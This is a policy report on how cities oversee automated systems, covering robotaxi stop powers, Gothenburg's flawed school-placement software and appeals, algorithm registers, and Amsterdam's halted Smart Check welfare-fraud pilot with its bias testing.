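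San Francisco could only object, because companies must tell a city which roads they will use, and on which days and times, but do not need its agreement.

| Body | What it controls | How it can stop a car or a service |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Permits to test and to serve the public | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |
| Public Utilities Commission | Robotaxi passenger service | Withhold permission to carry paying passengers |
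| NHTSA | Vehicle safety across the United States | Press for a recall |
| City police, fire and emergency staff | Emergencies and traffic enforcement | Order cars out of an emergency area and report violations to the DMV |

The city's powers in the last row come from a law that California's legislature passed in 2024 in response to San Francisco's public safety officials. Its main provisions took effect in July 2026. Police cannot easily ticket a car with no driver, so an officer who sees a violation can now issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. The notice carries no fine under the DMV's regulation, but it gives the agency evidence from outside the company. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*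 (2026) presents the notices as a way for police to cite companies for moving violations.

Emergency officials can also send a message declaring an area off limits. Within two minutes of that message, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This deadline covers only the instruction, so a fire crew may still find a car blocking a hydrant after the two minutes are up. The crew can call a dedicated line, which the company must answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car or have it move.

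This power covers only sudden emergencies. A city cannot use it to keep robotaxis away from a school for a term, and it would not normally apply to planned roadworks like those in Phoenix. For roadworks, the city's best option is to publish accurate closure schedules, because companies must keep their maps up to date and consider reliable public information when appropriate.

The 30-second line is also most likely to fail when a city most needs it. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo's cars stopped in the road. If 200 cars stopped at once, with ten remote staff on duty and each case taking three minutes, the last car would wait an hour. The DMV requires companies to explain how they decide how many remote staff to have available, and a city should ask whether they have allowed for a blackout.

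### London's power to refuse

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government grants permits for driverless passenger services. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Before granting a permit, the government must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially.

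San Francisco could have used such a power in 2023 to refuse consent until the companies dealt with the blocked streets. But a licensing authority might refuse in order to protect its existing taxi drivers, and a company that wants to serve a whole region may need consent from many authorities. Consent also mainly gives an authority control over whether a service starts. If cars began driving into roadworks a year later, the national government would decide whether to suspend the permit.

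Nobody has yet tested the arrangement on a large service. The government planned to allow pilots from spring 2026, and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that Waymo intended to launch in London by the end of the year. In mid-November Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, apparently all in the United States.

### Writing a stop procedure for a city's own pilot

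A city has more control over a service it runs itself. California's new rules let public bodies run driverless shuttles for up to 15 passengers, alone or with a partner. If a city tests three of them between a railway station and a hospital, the manufacturer still needs the DMV's permits, but the city can put its own conditions in the contract.

The city should first define an incident. California requires reports of crashes, of system failures and of cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need someone to drive or retrieve them. During testing, companies must also report hard braking, which can reveal near misses. But a car that drives smoothly through a closed construction zone has neither crashed nor got stuck, and the software may not have registered a failure. The city's definition should therefore also include entering a closed area, ignoring a police officer or crossing guard, and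 leaving the approved route.

The reporting deadline should depend on how quickly someone may need to act. Once a service is open to the public, California collects reports of stuck cars every quarter, which is often enough to spot trends but far too slow for deciding whether to stop a service. If the DMV had relied on quarterly reports, it might not have heard about the three cars on US 101 until 31 December. For the shuttles, the city could require a call within an hour of any injury or entry into a closed area, a written account within a day, and a monthly summary of everything else.

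The city also needs access to the recordings. California requires a car to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The disputed part of the Cruise video came after the first impact, so the contract should also require recordings from the collision until the shuttle has stopped for good and any injured person is clear of it. It should let the city copy the recordings, so that nobody has to rely on seeing them over a video call, and require the company to describe in writing anything that happened after the collision.

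The city should practise halting a shuttle before the first passenger boards. The manufacturer's remote staff must be able to bring it to a controlled stop, and where it stops matters. Traffic signals can fall back on flashing lights, but a shuttle that stops in the hospital's ambulance entrance could block an ambulance. In the Cruise crash, the car made the harm worse by moving after it had stopped. In a useful drill, a firefighter who has never seen the shuttle would call the emergency number, halt the shuttle and get it out of the way while someone times each step. The city should repeat the drill at night and with all three shuttles stopped at once.

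The contract should list partial restrictions so that officials do not have to invent them under pressure. The city might put an attendant back on board after a near miss, close one street after a shuttle enters roadworks there, and stop all three shuttles after an injury or a false report. If the cause is unknown or lies in shared software, the restriction should cover every shuttle, so that the city does not repeat Waymo's mistake in Phoenix.

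Frequent stops also do harm, because a patient who misses the shuttle may miss an appointment. The city should budget for an attendant or a replacement minibus, since either makes it easier to stop early.

Terms for restarting need the most care, because a company can believe in a fix that does not work. Waymo's cars were back in a construction zone about three months after they began returning to freeways. Dnistran reports that in November NHTSA opened an investigation into another Waymo fix, meant to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. Under the DMV's rules, a company with a suspended testing permit is asked to describe how it has dealt with the problem, but a city should ask the company to demonstrate that its fix works.

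Suppose the shuttles have to pass 60 staged road closures that the manufacturer has not seen, with different signs, lighting and layouts. Like the 50 test questions for New York's chatbot, these tests would expose a common fault more reliably than a rare one. A shuttle that fails one closure in a hundred would still have a 55% chance of passing all 60, so the city should also watch for the same fault after the restart.

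A company can also return at an earlier stage, as Pony.ai did. One of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in California in October 2021. Tiny rounding differences had caused the software to detect a false mismatch in the car's location data and shut itself off less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. NHTSA accepted the company's correction for the three affected vehicles. The DMV, which had withdrawn the company's permit, restored it by late 2022 but required a safety driver. The city's shuttles could return with an attendant on board, then run without one outside the hospital's busiest hours. They would go back to the full timetable only after a month without a repeat of the fault.

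## Giving notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Somebody usually sees a shuttle drive into roadworks, but when software wrongly stops a tenant's help with rent, the tenant may be the only person who can tell. To contest the decision, the tenant needs to know that the city used software, why it stopped the payments and which data it relied on. Someone must have the power to change the result, and the tenant must be able to pay the rent in the meantime. In 2020, software in Gothenburg assigned hundreds of children to the wrong schools, and most of them never got the mistake corrected.

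### A letter that a tenant can answer

Suppose the software stopped the payments because it matched the tenant with someone else's earnings. If the letter gives the reason only as "income above the limit", the tenant can't tell where the mistake is. A better letter might read: "Our software matched you, by name and date of birth, with a tax record showing $3,900 in wages from Harbor Foods in March. The limit is $2,800. If you did not work there, call the number below by 14 May. We will keep paying until a caseworker has checked." A tenant who has never worked for Harbor Foods can probably settle the matter in one call.

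Some authorities don't even give notice. Trelleborg did not tell applicants about its automation of social assistance, according to the Eticas Foundation. People who ask may also be refused. In December 2023 Tom Elsbury, the founder of a research tax relief business, asked Britain's tax authority, HMRC, about its use of large language models. HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it. The dispute went to a tribunal, which ruled in favour of disclosure, according to Linklaters' *UK's HMRC ordered to provide details regarding use of AI*. Few tenants would go to a tribunal to find out whether software had been used on their file.

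Countries differ on whether an authority must also reveal the software's code. A comparative law project asked lawyers from several countries about invented cases. In one, a man has to repay money and pay a penalty because of a biased fraud-detection algorithm. In Austria, he would have no right to the source code, because it need not form part of the reasons for the decision, but a court could set the decision aside if it discriminated against him (Zußner, 2026, *Case 6*). In China, an authority that refuses a licence must disclose the algorithm unless it shows that the algorithm is a state or trade secret (*Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence*, 2026). Wang (2026), in *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System*, traces this openness to a series of recent statutes and regulations. The exception for trade secrets could still cover much of the software that cities buy.

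The name of the employer is enough for the tenant to challenge the match without seeing the code, provided that the caseworker who takes the call can overrule the match. A caseworker who can only run the software again will get the same answer. The correction also has to reach the agency that supplied the record, or next month's download may bring the error back.

One objection to paying during an appeal is that people will appeal just to keep the money. Suppose 100 tenants who each receive $900 a month appeal, the city takes a month to decide, and 40 of them win. The city advances $54,000 to the 60 who lose and can recover some of it later. If it pays nobody, 40 households go a month without rent money they were owed, and some may lose their homes. The Dutch authorities were much harsher with childcare benefits. Johan Hirschfeldt's chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025),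 a collection of essays on automation in government, describes how they recovered money, without further investigation, from families their software had picked out.

### Gothenburg's school places

Administrators in Gothenburg allocated school places with spreadsheets until 2020, when the city used software to place about 12,000 pupils for the autumn. Under Swedish law, children should go to the school their parents choose unless this would keep another child out of a nearby school. If a city ranks children by distance, it has to measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured straight-line distance instead, ignoring the wide river that divides the city.

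In an invented example, one place is left at a school by a river. Alva lives on the opposite bank, 900 metres away in a straight line but 6 kilometres by road. Bilal lives on the school's side, 1.2 kilometres away in a straight line and 1.5 kilometres on foot. The software uses straight-line distance, so it gives the place to Alva, who now has a long commute. Bilal goes to another school, where he takes the place of a child who lives next door to it. The wrong measurement has changed where three children go to school, including one who lives nowhere near the river.

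Parents got the results on the afternoon of 30 April. One of the parents was Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. In her chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad, she recalls that the software had split her son's class among eight schools. Four children from the same block got places at four different schools. About a hundred children from Majorna, near the city centre, got places at Lindholmen, which looks close on a map but which they could reach only by tram, bus and boat.

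According to preliminary figures in Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), 13% of families got none of the schools they had asked for, up from 4% the year before, even though parents could now list five schools instead of three. About 875 families appealed, and about 2,500 asked to change schools.

Estimates of how many children the errors affected vary, partly because they count different things. The city offered to correct the placements of 450 children whose new schools were more than eight kilometres away, its own limit for the oldest pupils. *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2022), which describes a seminar by Kronblad, puts the number of wrongly placed children at more than 1,000. In a 2025 article for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), Kronblad wrote that about 700 children had to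 finish lower secondary school at the wrong school. An exact number would require rerunning the allocation with walking distances and the same preferences.

According to Kronblad's account of the city auditors' March 2021 report, headteachers and the software's developers had warned the school authority about the straight-line distances, but it had ignored the warnings. It had entered wrong addresses for some schools and given too little weight to parents' wishes. It had made only a few spot checks before sending out the decisions, partly because it feared that administrators might be tempted to alter individual ones. Staff had not referred placements that went against parents' wishes to a supervisor, although the authority's own rules required it, and the official who formally made the decisions had never seen them.

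Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) records that the auditors gave the political committee in charge of schools two recommendations and an *anmärkning*, their most serious grade of criticism, but still supported discharging its members from liability for the year. By then the children were most of the way through their first year at the schools assigned by the software.

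### Why Kronblad lost in court

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. Kronblad wanted the court to examine whether the whole process, including the code, was lawful, so that the city would have to allocate every place again if it lost. Kronblad argued that software had made the decisions, which no municipality could lawfully allow at the time, and that the software had used straight-line distances and disregarded parents' choices.

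The evidence was a statistical analysis of the actual placements, from which Kronblad inferred the rule that must have produced them. The code itself would have been better evidence, but Kronblad had asked the city for it in about 20 emails and received neither the code nor a formal refusal.

The city replied that it had taken parents' wishes into account as best it could and that the software had only supported its staff's decisions. It submitted no evidence for either claim. The administrative court, which never looked at the code, held that Kronblad had to "prove that the placement decisions were made by computer software" and that an analysis of the results was not enough.

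The court had some reason to be cautious. Kronblad was asking it to undo about 12,000 decisions a few months before the school year, and 78% of families had got their first choice. Someone who asks for that much disruption should normally have to justify it. But only the city could show how its software measured distance, and it could have done so easily. Kronblad points out that the court had a duty to investigate and could have requested the material itself. Swedish courts also sometimes shift the burden of proof when only one side has access to the evidence.

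The administrative court of appeal refused to hear the case. Kronblad then applied to the Supreme Administrative Court and, while the application was pending, sent it the auditors' report, which supported the claims about automation, distance and parents' wishes. That court also refused to hear the case and gave no reasons. No court has ruled on whether the software was lawful.

The Adam Smith Institute's *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI* replied to Kronblad that the local authority was at fault, not the algorithm. Kronblad, who described the software as simple and free of AI, would accept much of this. The think tank's point also makes the court's decision harder to defend, because a judge needs no technical training to understand that children cannot walk across a river.

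### One appeal at a time

An individual appeal would not have changed the rule, so Kronblad did not simply appeal for a different school. In the invented example, Alva's parents might appeal and win, but Bilal and the child from the third school would stay where they are, and the software would make the same mistake the following year.

Bilal's parents would also have trouble building a case. They know their own address and the schools they listed. If they ask why he lost the place, the city can truthfully answer that its system shows another child living closer. They cannot see where that child lives or how the city measured the distance, so the decision looks correct. Parents in Gothenburg recognised the pattern only by phoning one another and comparing results.

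An appeal system also favours families with the time and confidence to use it. Suppose software wrongly places 1,000 children, 300 of their families appeal and 200 win. The other 800 children stay wrongly placed. Once someone has noticed the cause, the city could find them all by recalculating every distance, which a computer can do in minutes.

Gothenburg did something like this for its fourth-year pupils. In May 2020 it reviewed every pupil given an unwanted place too far from home, including those whose families had not appealed, because it wanted to treat everyone equally. It offered about 70 children another school. Each family could accept the offer or keep the original place, and no other child lost a place as a result.

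The authority handled the other cases in a less orderly way. An outside review, summarised in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), found that the authority's instructions had changed during the work, so staff had not treated all cases alike. Staff had no case-management system and did not agree on how far they could consider a child's particular circumstances. Parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual case officers. The reviewers found no child in their sample who had gained a place through this pressure, but they saw a risk that staff had changed decisions without good reason.

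Delay made the mistakes harder to fix. When the authority finished processing requests to change schools, many schools were full and it could not offer everyone a new place, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten*. A family could therefore be right about the distance and still not get a new place.

A city can make individual appeals more useful by recording why each one succeeded. If the cause lies in the rule or the data, staff should search for every other case with the same cause. In Gothenburg, two or three complaints from Majorna could have been enough to start that search.

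### Access to Trelleborg's software

Kronblad never got a refusal to appeal against, but a journalist seeking code from Trelleborg municipality won in court. Kaun's *Sueing the Algorithm* recounts that the journalist, Freddi Ramel, unsuccessfully asked the municipality several times for the code behind its social assistance decisions and also approached the Danish company that had written it. Ramel then went to an administrative court of appeal, arguing that the code fell under Sweden's principle of public access to official records. The court agreed and ruled that the municipality had to release it.

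The social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR tried a different approach. Its chief economist, Simon Vinge, who later co-edited *Algorithmic Rule*, had asked Trelleborg for information about the automation. *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun, 2020) describes this as a request for a decision tree and a screenshot. The municipality did not respond, and in 2018 or 2019 (accounts differ) Vinge complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who supervise Swedish public authorities. By autumn 2020 the union had not heard back from the Ombudsmen.

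After Ramel's victory, journalists at the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* also asked for the code. Trelleborg passed the request to the Danish company and forwarded the files it received without checking them for sensitive data. The files contained residents' names, personal identity numbers and information about older people's care at home. AlgorithmWatch reported that the leak exposed the data of hundreds of people. According to J++'s *Algorithm investigations*, a list of the journalists' stories, Trelleborg later reported the leak.

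The leak is a poor argument for secrecy because it came from careless handling, and code should not contain residents' records. AlgorithmWatch's analysis of the code brought little transparency, which is a stronger reason to doubt the value of disclosing it. The decision tree the union had asked for was probably more useful. A caseworker or an applicant can follow a decision tree and see at which branch a case went wrong, whereas reading code takes a specialist, and the code may depend on settings stored elsewhere.

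Sweden's access law worked for Ramel because the courts could review the municipality's refusal. A city that doesn't answer is harder to challenge. Councils should therefore set a deadline for answering requests about automated decisions and treat silence after that date as a refusal that the resident can take to court.

### What algorithm registers contain

With an algorithm register, residents do not have to request basic facts about each system separately. In 2020, it was so hard to find out where Swedish agencies used automated decisions that Kaun wrote to 321 of them to ask.

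By April 2026, the Dutch national register held more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations. That is only two to three per organisation on average, so many systems are probably missing. Some entries help people appeal. Amsterdam's entry on parking fines, for example, gives the deadline for objecting. Helsinki's register is much smaller. When it opened in 2020, it listed mainly chatbots and a system for managing library stock, which are easy to describe openly because they make few decisions about people.

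New York City publishes an annual list of algorithmic tools under Local Law 35. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) shows that 58 agencies took part for 2025. Nineteen of them, up from 11 in 2022, reported a total of 86 tools. The other 39 reported none, including the agencies responsible for buildings, finance and public housing.

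A count of zero may be correct, because a tool must pass three tests to appear on the list. It must use machine learning, predictive analytics or something similar, it must make or help make decisions, and those decisions must materially affect the public. A simple distance rule like Gothenburg's could fail the first test, even though it moved hundreds of children.

| Question a resident might ask | Entry for the child welfare agency's severe-harm score |
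|---|---|
| What is it for? | Choosing about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review |
| Does it act on its own? | No, staff may use or ignore the ranking |
| What data did the agency use to build it? | About 815,000 observations from its records for 2012 to 2022 |
| Did the agency test it? | Yes, on another 205,000 observations |
| How often is it wrong? | Not given |
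| Can a family challenge its score? | Not given |

This is more information than critics of the tool once had. According to the entry, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. But a parent under investigation still can't learn from the entry how many families the software ranks wrongly.

Another of the agency's tools ranks families receiving its support by how likely they are to apply for a homeless shelter. The agency uses the ranking as one way of choosing whom to consider for 100 housing vouchers. A family near the bottom will probably never receive a refusal letter, because nobody has formally refused it anything. A public list of such tools may be the only notice residents get.

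### Who uses the registers

There is little sign that residents, journalists or councillors have used a register to challenge a system. Parents in Gothenburg compared their children's placements, and Ramel went to court. Reporters tested New York's chatbot themselves. None of these challenges appears to have begun with a register entry.

The best evidence of public influence comes from the register itself. In the summer of 2025, New York held four sessions at library branches in Queens, with 10 to 30 people at each. Feedback from attendees led the city to ask agencies how autonomous each tool is, how often they use it and where residents can read more about it. The four levels of autonomy run from "informative" to "fully autonomous" and closely match the ladder of autonomy from suggestion to later audit. Journalists also use the register. Vital City based a data story on it in November 2026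 and noted that New York is one of only a few cities to publish one.

*If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* offers one explanation for why publishing information does not ensure that anyone is held to account. Public bodies and companies often build these systems together, which again makes it hard to tell who is responsible (the "problem of many hands"), and trade secrets hide part of the answer. A more ordinary explanation is that people look for help when they receive a bad decision, and nothing in the decision directs them to the register.

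A link in every decision letter would fix part of this, provided the entry gave the rule in plain words, the date of the last change, the latest error rate and the number of successful appeals. Timing matters too. Gothenburg's families chose their schools in November and December 2019. If the city had published the sentence "We measure distance in a straight line" at that point, someone in Majorna would very likely have objected months before the software placed any children.

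### Correcting an error for everyone

The remedy for a faulty rule is to reopen every case it decided, whether or not the person complained. The city can do this only if its records show which software version and data it used in each case. Financial errors are then fairly simple to correct, because the city can cancel the debt or fine and repay what people have paid, plus any late fees they incurred. It should not make people apply, because those who never noticed the mistake would miss out again. New York corrected its mistaken bus-camera tickets without requiring people to apply, but Dutch drivers usually have to object first.

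Delay makes such a correction far more expensive. Hirschfeldt compares the Dutch benefits case with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment from welfare recipients. The Australian government had ignored its own lawyers' advice that the scheme had no legal basis, and warnings from staff who understood its effects. Both states had to pay to defend their systems, correct the errors, compensate people and hold inquiries.

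A city can return money more easily than a school place. Running Gothenburg's allocation again would have taken places from children who were happy with them. A city could instead hold back 2% of its places until it has dealt with the appeals. With 12,000 pupils, that would be 240 places, enough for all the fourth-year corrections but not for the 700 children who finished at the wrong school. Holding back places would also give some families a worse first offer, so the city would still do better to check the distances before making offers.

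Groups can sometimes get a court to strike down a whole system. In February 2020 a coalition that included a large Dutch labour union won a case against SyRI, which combined government data to pick out people for fraud checks. The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* reports that the judge found SyRI breached the right to private life. SyRI had been based on legislation since 2014, so the coalition could challenge the law without proving what the software had done to any particular person. Kronblad had no such law to challenge and had to prove facts that only the city knew. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, expect such cases to matter more in Australia, where new regulation faces political resistance and much depends on enforcing existing law.

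Kronblad's main proposal is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a public body has to show that its software is lawful. Kronblad also wants courts to be able to review the code as well as individual decisions. These changes could let anyone unhappy with a decision force a city to defend its software in court. A court could prevent most of these cases by requiring some initial evidence of a pattern, such as the placements from Majorna, before the burden moves to the city.

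The city's task would then be manageable. Gothenburg could have taken 50 pairs of homes and schools, some on opposite banks of the river, and shown the court the software's distance for each pair alongside the walking distance. A city that ran this test before launch would already have the evidence. If a city could not get the figures from its vendor, it would lose the case, so it has good reason to secure access to them in the contract.

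## Deciding whether to expand, change or stop the pilot

A city that tests its software before launch still has to decide what results would justify continuing. Amsterdam spent several years building and testing Smart Check, a system that flagged welfare applications for investigation, and ran it on real applicants in 2023. The city then ended the pilot because it could not be certain that the system did not discriminate. There were better reasons to stop, and no pilot could have provided that certainty.

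### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit the applicant's home, and payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures reported in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

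The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial review. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of those investigations. One internal document projected that the system would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check was decision support. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Applications without a flag went to ordinary staff, who could still refer them to the investigators.

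The model used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each data point raised or lowered a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

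The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, points out that investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will tend to overestimate how many people need investigating. The labels also depended on the investigators' judgement, so the model could learn any prejudice in their past work.

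### The participation council says no

In autumn 2021 the project team presented its plan to the participation council, whose members included people on benefits and representatives of interest groups. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, describes the council's input on the design as valuable. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project altogether. It considered the use of age to be discriminatory, objected to the lack of democratic control, and argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

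If 300 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that flags 80% of those and only 5% of the rest will flag 240 fraudulent applications and 485 honest ones. Two-thirds of the people it sends to investigators will have committed no fraud. However, caseworkers face the same problem, so this is an argument against broad screening by anyone. Smart Check was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so it had more to find than the 3% assumed here.

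The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. The council had no power to block it and stopped taking part.

### Four ways to be fair

The city had to choose how to measure bias before it could test for it. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model, and the results conflict.

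| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Judging by the figures, investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot perform equally well for both on every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

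In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, 14% more likely to wrongly flag men, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured wrongful flags by its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

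The team then corrected the training data by giving some past cases more weight than others. For example, suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western ones. If each of those 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17, both groups have 52.5 problem cases. Adjusting the cases without problems in the opposite direction keeps each group's total at 100. The model is then less likely to learn to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

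On the test data, the correction nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The team did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the project could continue "because it was fair".

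### Two accounts of the same pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check in the live pilot. The published accounts disagree about much of the rest.

| | The city | The journalists |
|---|---|---|
| When it ran | April to August 2023 in the project account, April to July in the register | June to August 2023 |
| Accuracy | Appeared better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags | About the same as the old method, with more investigations |
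| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

The two accounts of accuracy are hard to reconcile. If caseworkers flag 100 applications and are wrong about 50, and software flags 130 and is wrong at the same rate, wrongful flags rise to 65. The number could have fallen only if the city used a different baseline or counted something else.

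A comparison group would have settled this, but Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. It concluded that the city could no longer compare the model with the old process over the same months. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Perhaps staff looked at every application but nobody recorded an independent decision on whether to flag it.

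The disagreement about bias is easier to explain, because both sides may be right. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, which is plausible if it flagged about 10% of applicants and was wrong about half of those. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men. A system that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 36% of the time. On these assumed numbers, the journalists would have measured a real difference among the pilot's applicants, and the city would be right that this difference proved little about the model.

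Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that a model that had passed its tests after some adjustment turned out to be biased in real use. The same caution applies to this result. The adjustment may have gone too far, or the applicants may have changed. Some of the reversal may also have been chance.

Flagging too many cases was a more ordinary fault. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low, at 0.56, and could easily have raised it.

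### How the city stopped

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, had objected before the pilot began. De Zwart argued that correcting for nationality could still disadvantage women with a migration background, or those among them living in certain postal codes, and that these biases would be hard to detect. In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the reasons were that the system risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be necessary or useful enough to justify the risk.

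De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But in late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The pilot had not met the city's condition that it be possible to rule out unintended and unwanted discrimination with certainty.

A council committee received the final evaluation in February 2024. The city's account gives the date as February 2023, which must be an error because the pilot had not yet begun. Two parties asked for a technical session, which took place in March, and on 17 April the council agreed with the alderman's decision. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but that is later than both decisions and conflicts with the organisation's own technical analysis.

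Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said council members first heard of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. The council examined the model in detail only after the alderman had stopped the pilot.

### What certainty would take

Imagine that software wrongly flags 30% of the applicants in one group and 35% of those in another. A city wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a gap where none exists. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

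7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370.

The two products measure how much each group's results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the gap between the groups. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of confidence. The city needs about 2,740 people in all. With 1,600 split evenly between the groups, it would have only a 57% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

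Gaps between groups are much harder to detect when one group is small. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for groups of unequal size. If one group made up a tenth of the 1,600 applicants, the city could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more.

A city may learn almost nothing about whether its pilot discriminates against very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates that if 30% of all applicants get an unfavourable result, at least six people in a group of ten must get one before a statistical test indicates discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for groups too small for a test to detect a violation. The group in De Zwart's example, migrant women in certain postal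 codes, could easily fall into that zone.

More data narrows the uncertainty but never removes it. With a million people in each group and a wrongful-flag rate of about 30%, the margin of error on the gap between two groups' rates would still be about 0.13 percentage points, and a smaller gap could go unnoticed. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. A perfectly fair system that goes through eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 34% chance of failing at least one.

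The extra year de Koning wanted would not have settled the matter either. Depending on whose dates are right, the pilot handled between 320 and 530 applications a month, so another 12 months would have added roughly 3,800 to 6,400. The city would have needed about 7,450 people of each sex to reliably detect the gap in the earlier example, in which 4.5% of men and 5.5% of women were wrongly flagged.

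A city can instead set a limit on the gap it will tolerate and require the pilot to show that the true gap is probably smaller. If the rate of wrongful flags is 30% and the software treats the groups alike, a limit of 5 percentage points requires about 1,440 people in each group, and a limit of 2 points requires about 9,000 in each. Choosing the limit is a political decision because it determines how much unequal treatment the city will risk in return for the system's benefits.

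### Was it right to stop?

Some people who worked on or studied Smart Check think the city held it to a standard its own staff could not meet. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

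Groot Wassink, the alderman who had stopped Smart Check because it could not rule out bias, later accepted part of this argument. In a draft letter to the council from mid-2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman wrote that the city could not prevent bias in how staff handled applications, because every human being has it. The alderman also promised a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to measure the effect of bias. Adding random checks is a good method, because investigators who check only suspicious applications never learn how many problems there are among the rest.

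The other view is that no test result could have justified the system. The participation council thought it intruded too far on people's privacy for the small amount of fraud it might find. De Zwart also doubted that a city should use people's past data to predict how they will behave, especially people who depend on welfare. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the participation council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too and said the council had always said so. On this view, the existing bias is a reason to investigate fewer people rather than to find a fairer way of choosing them.

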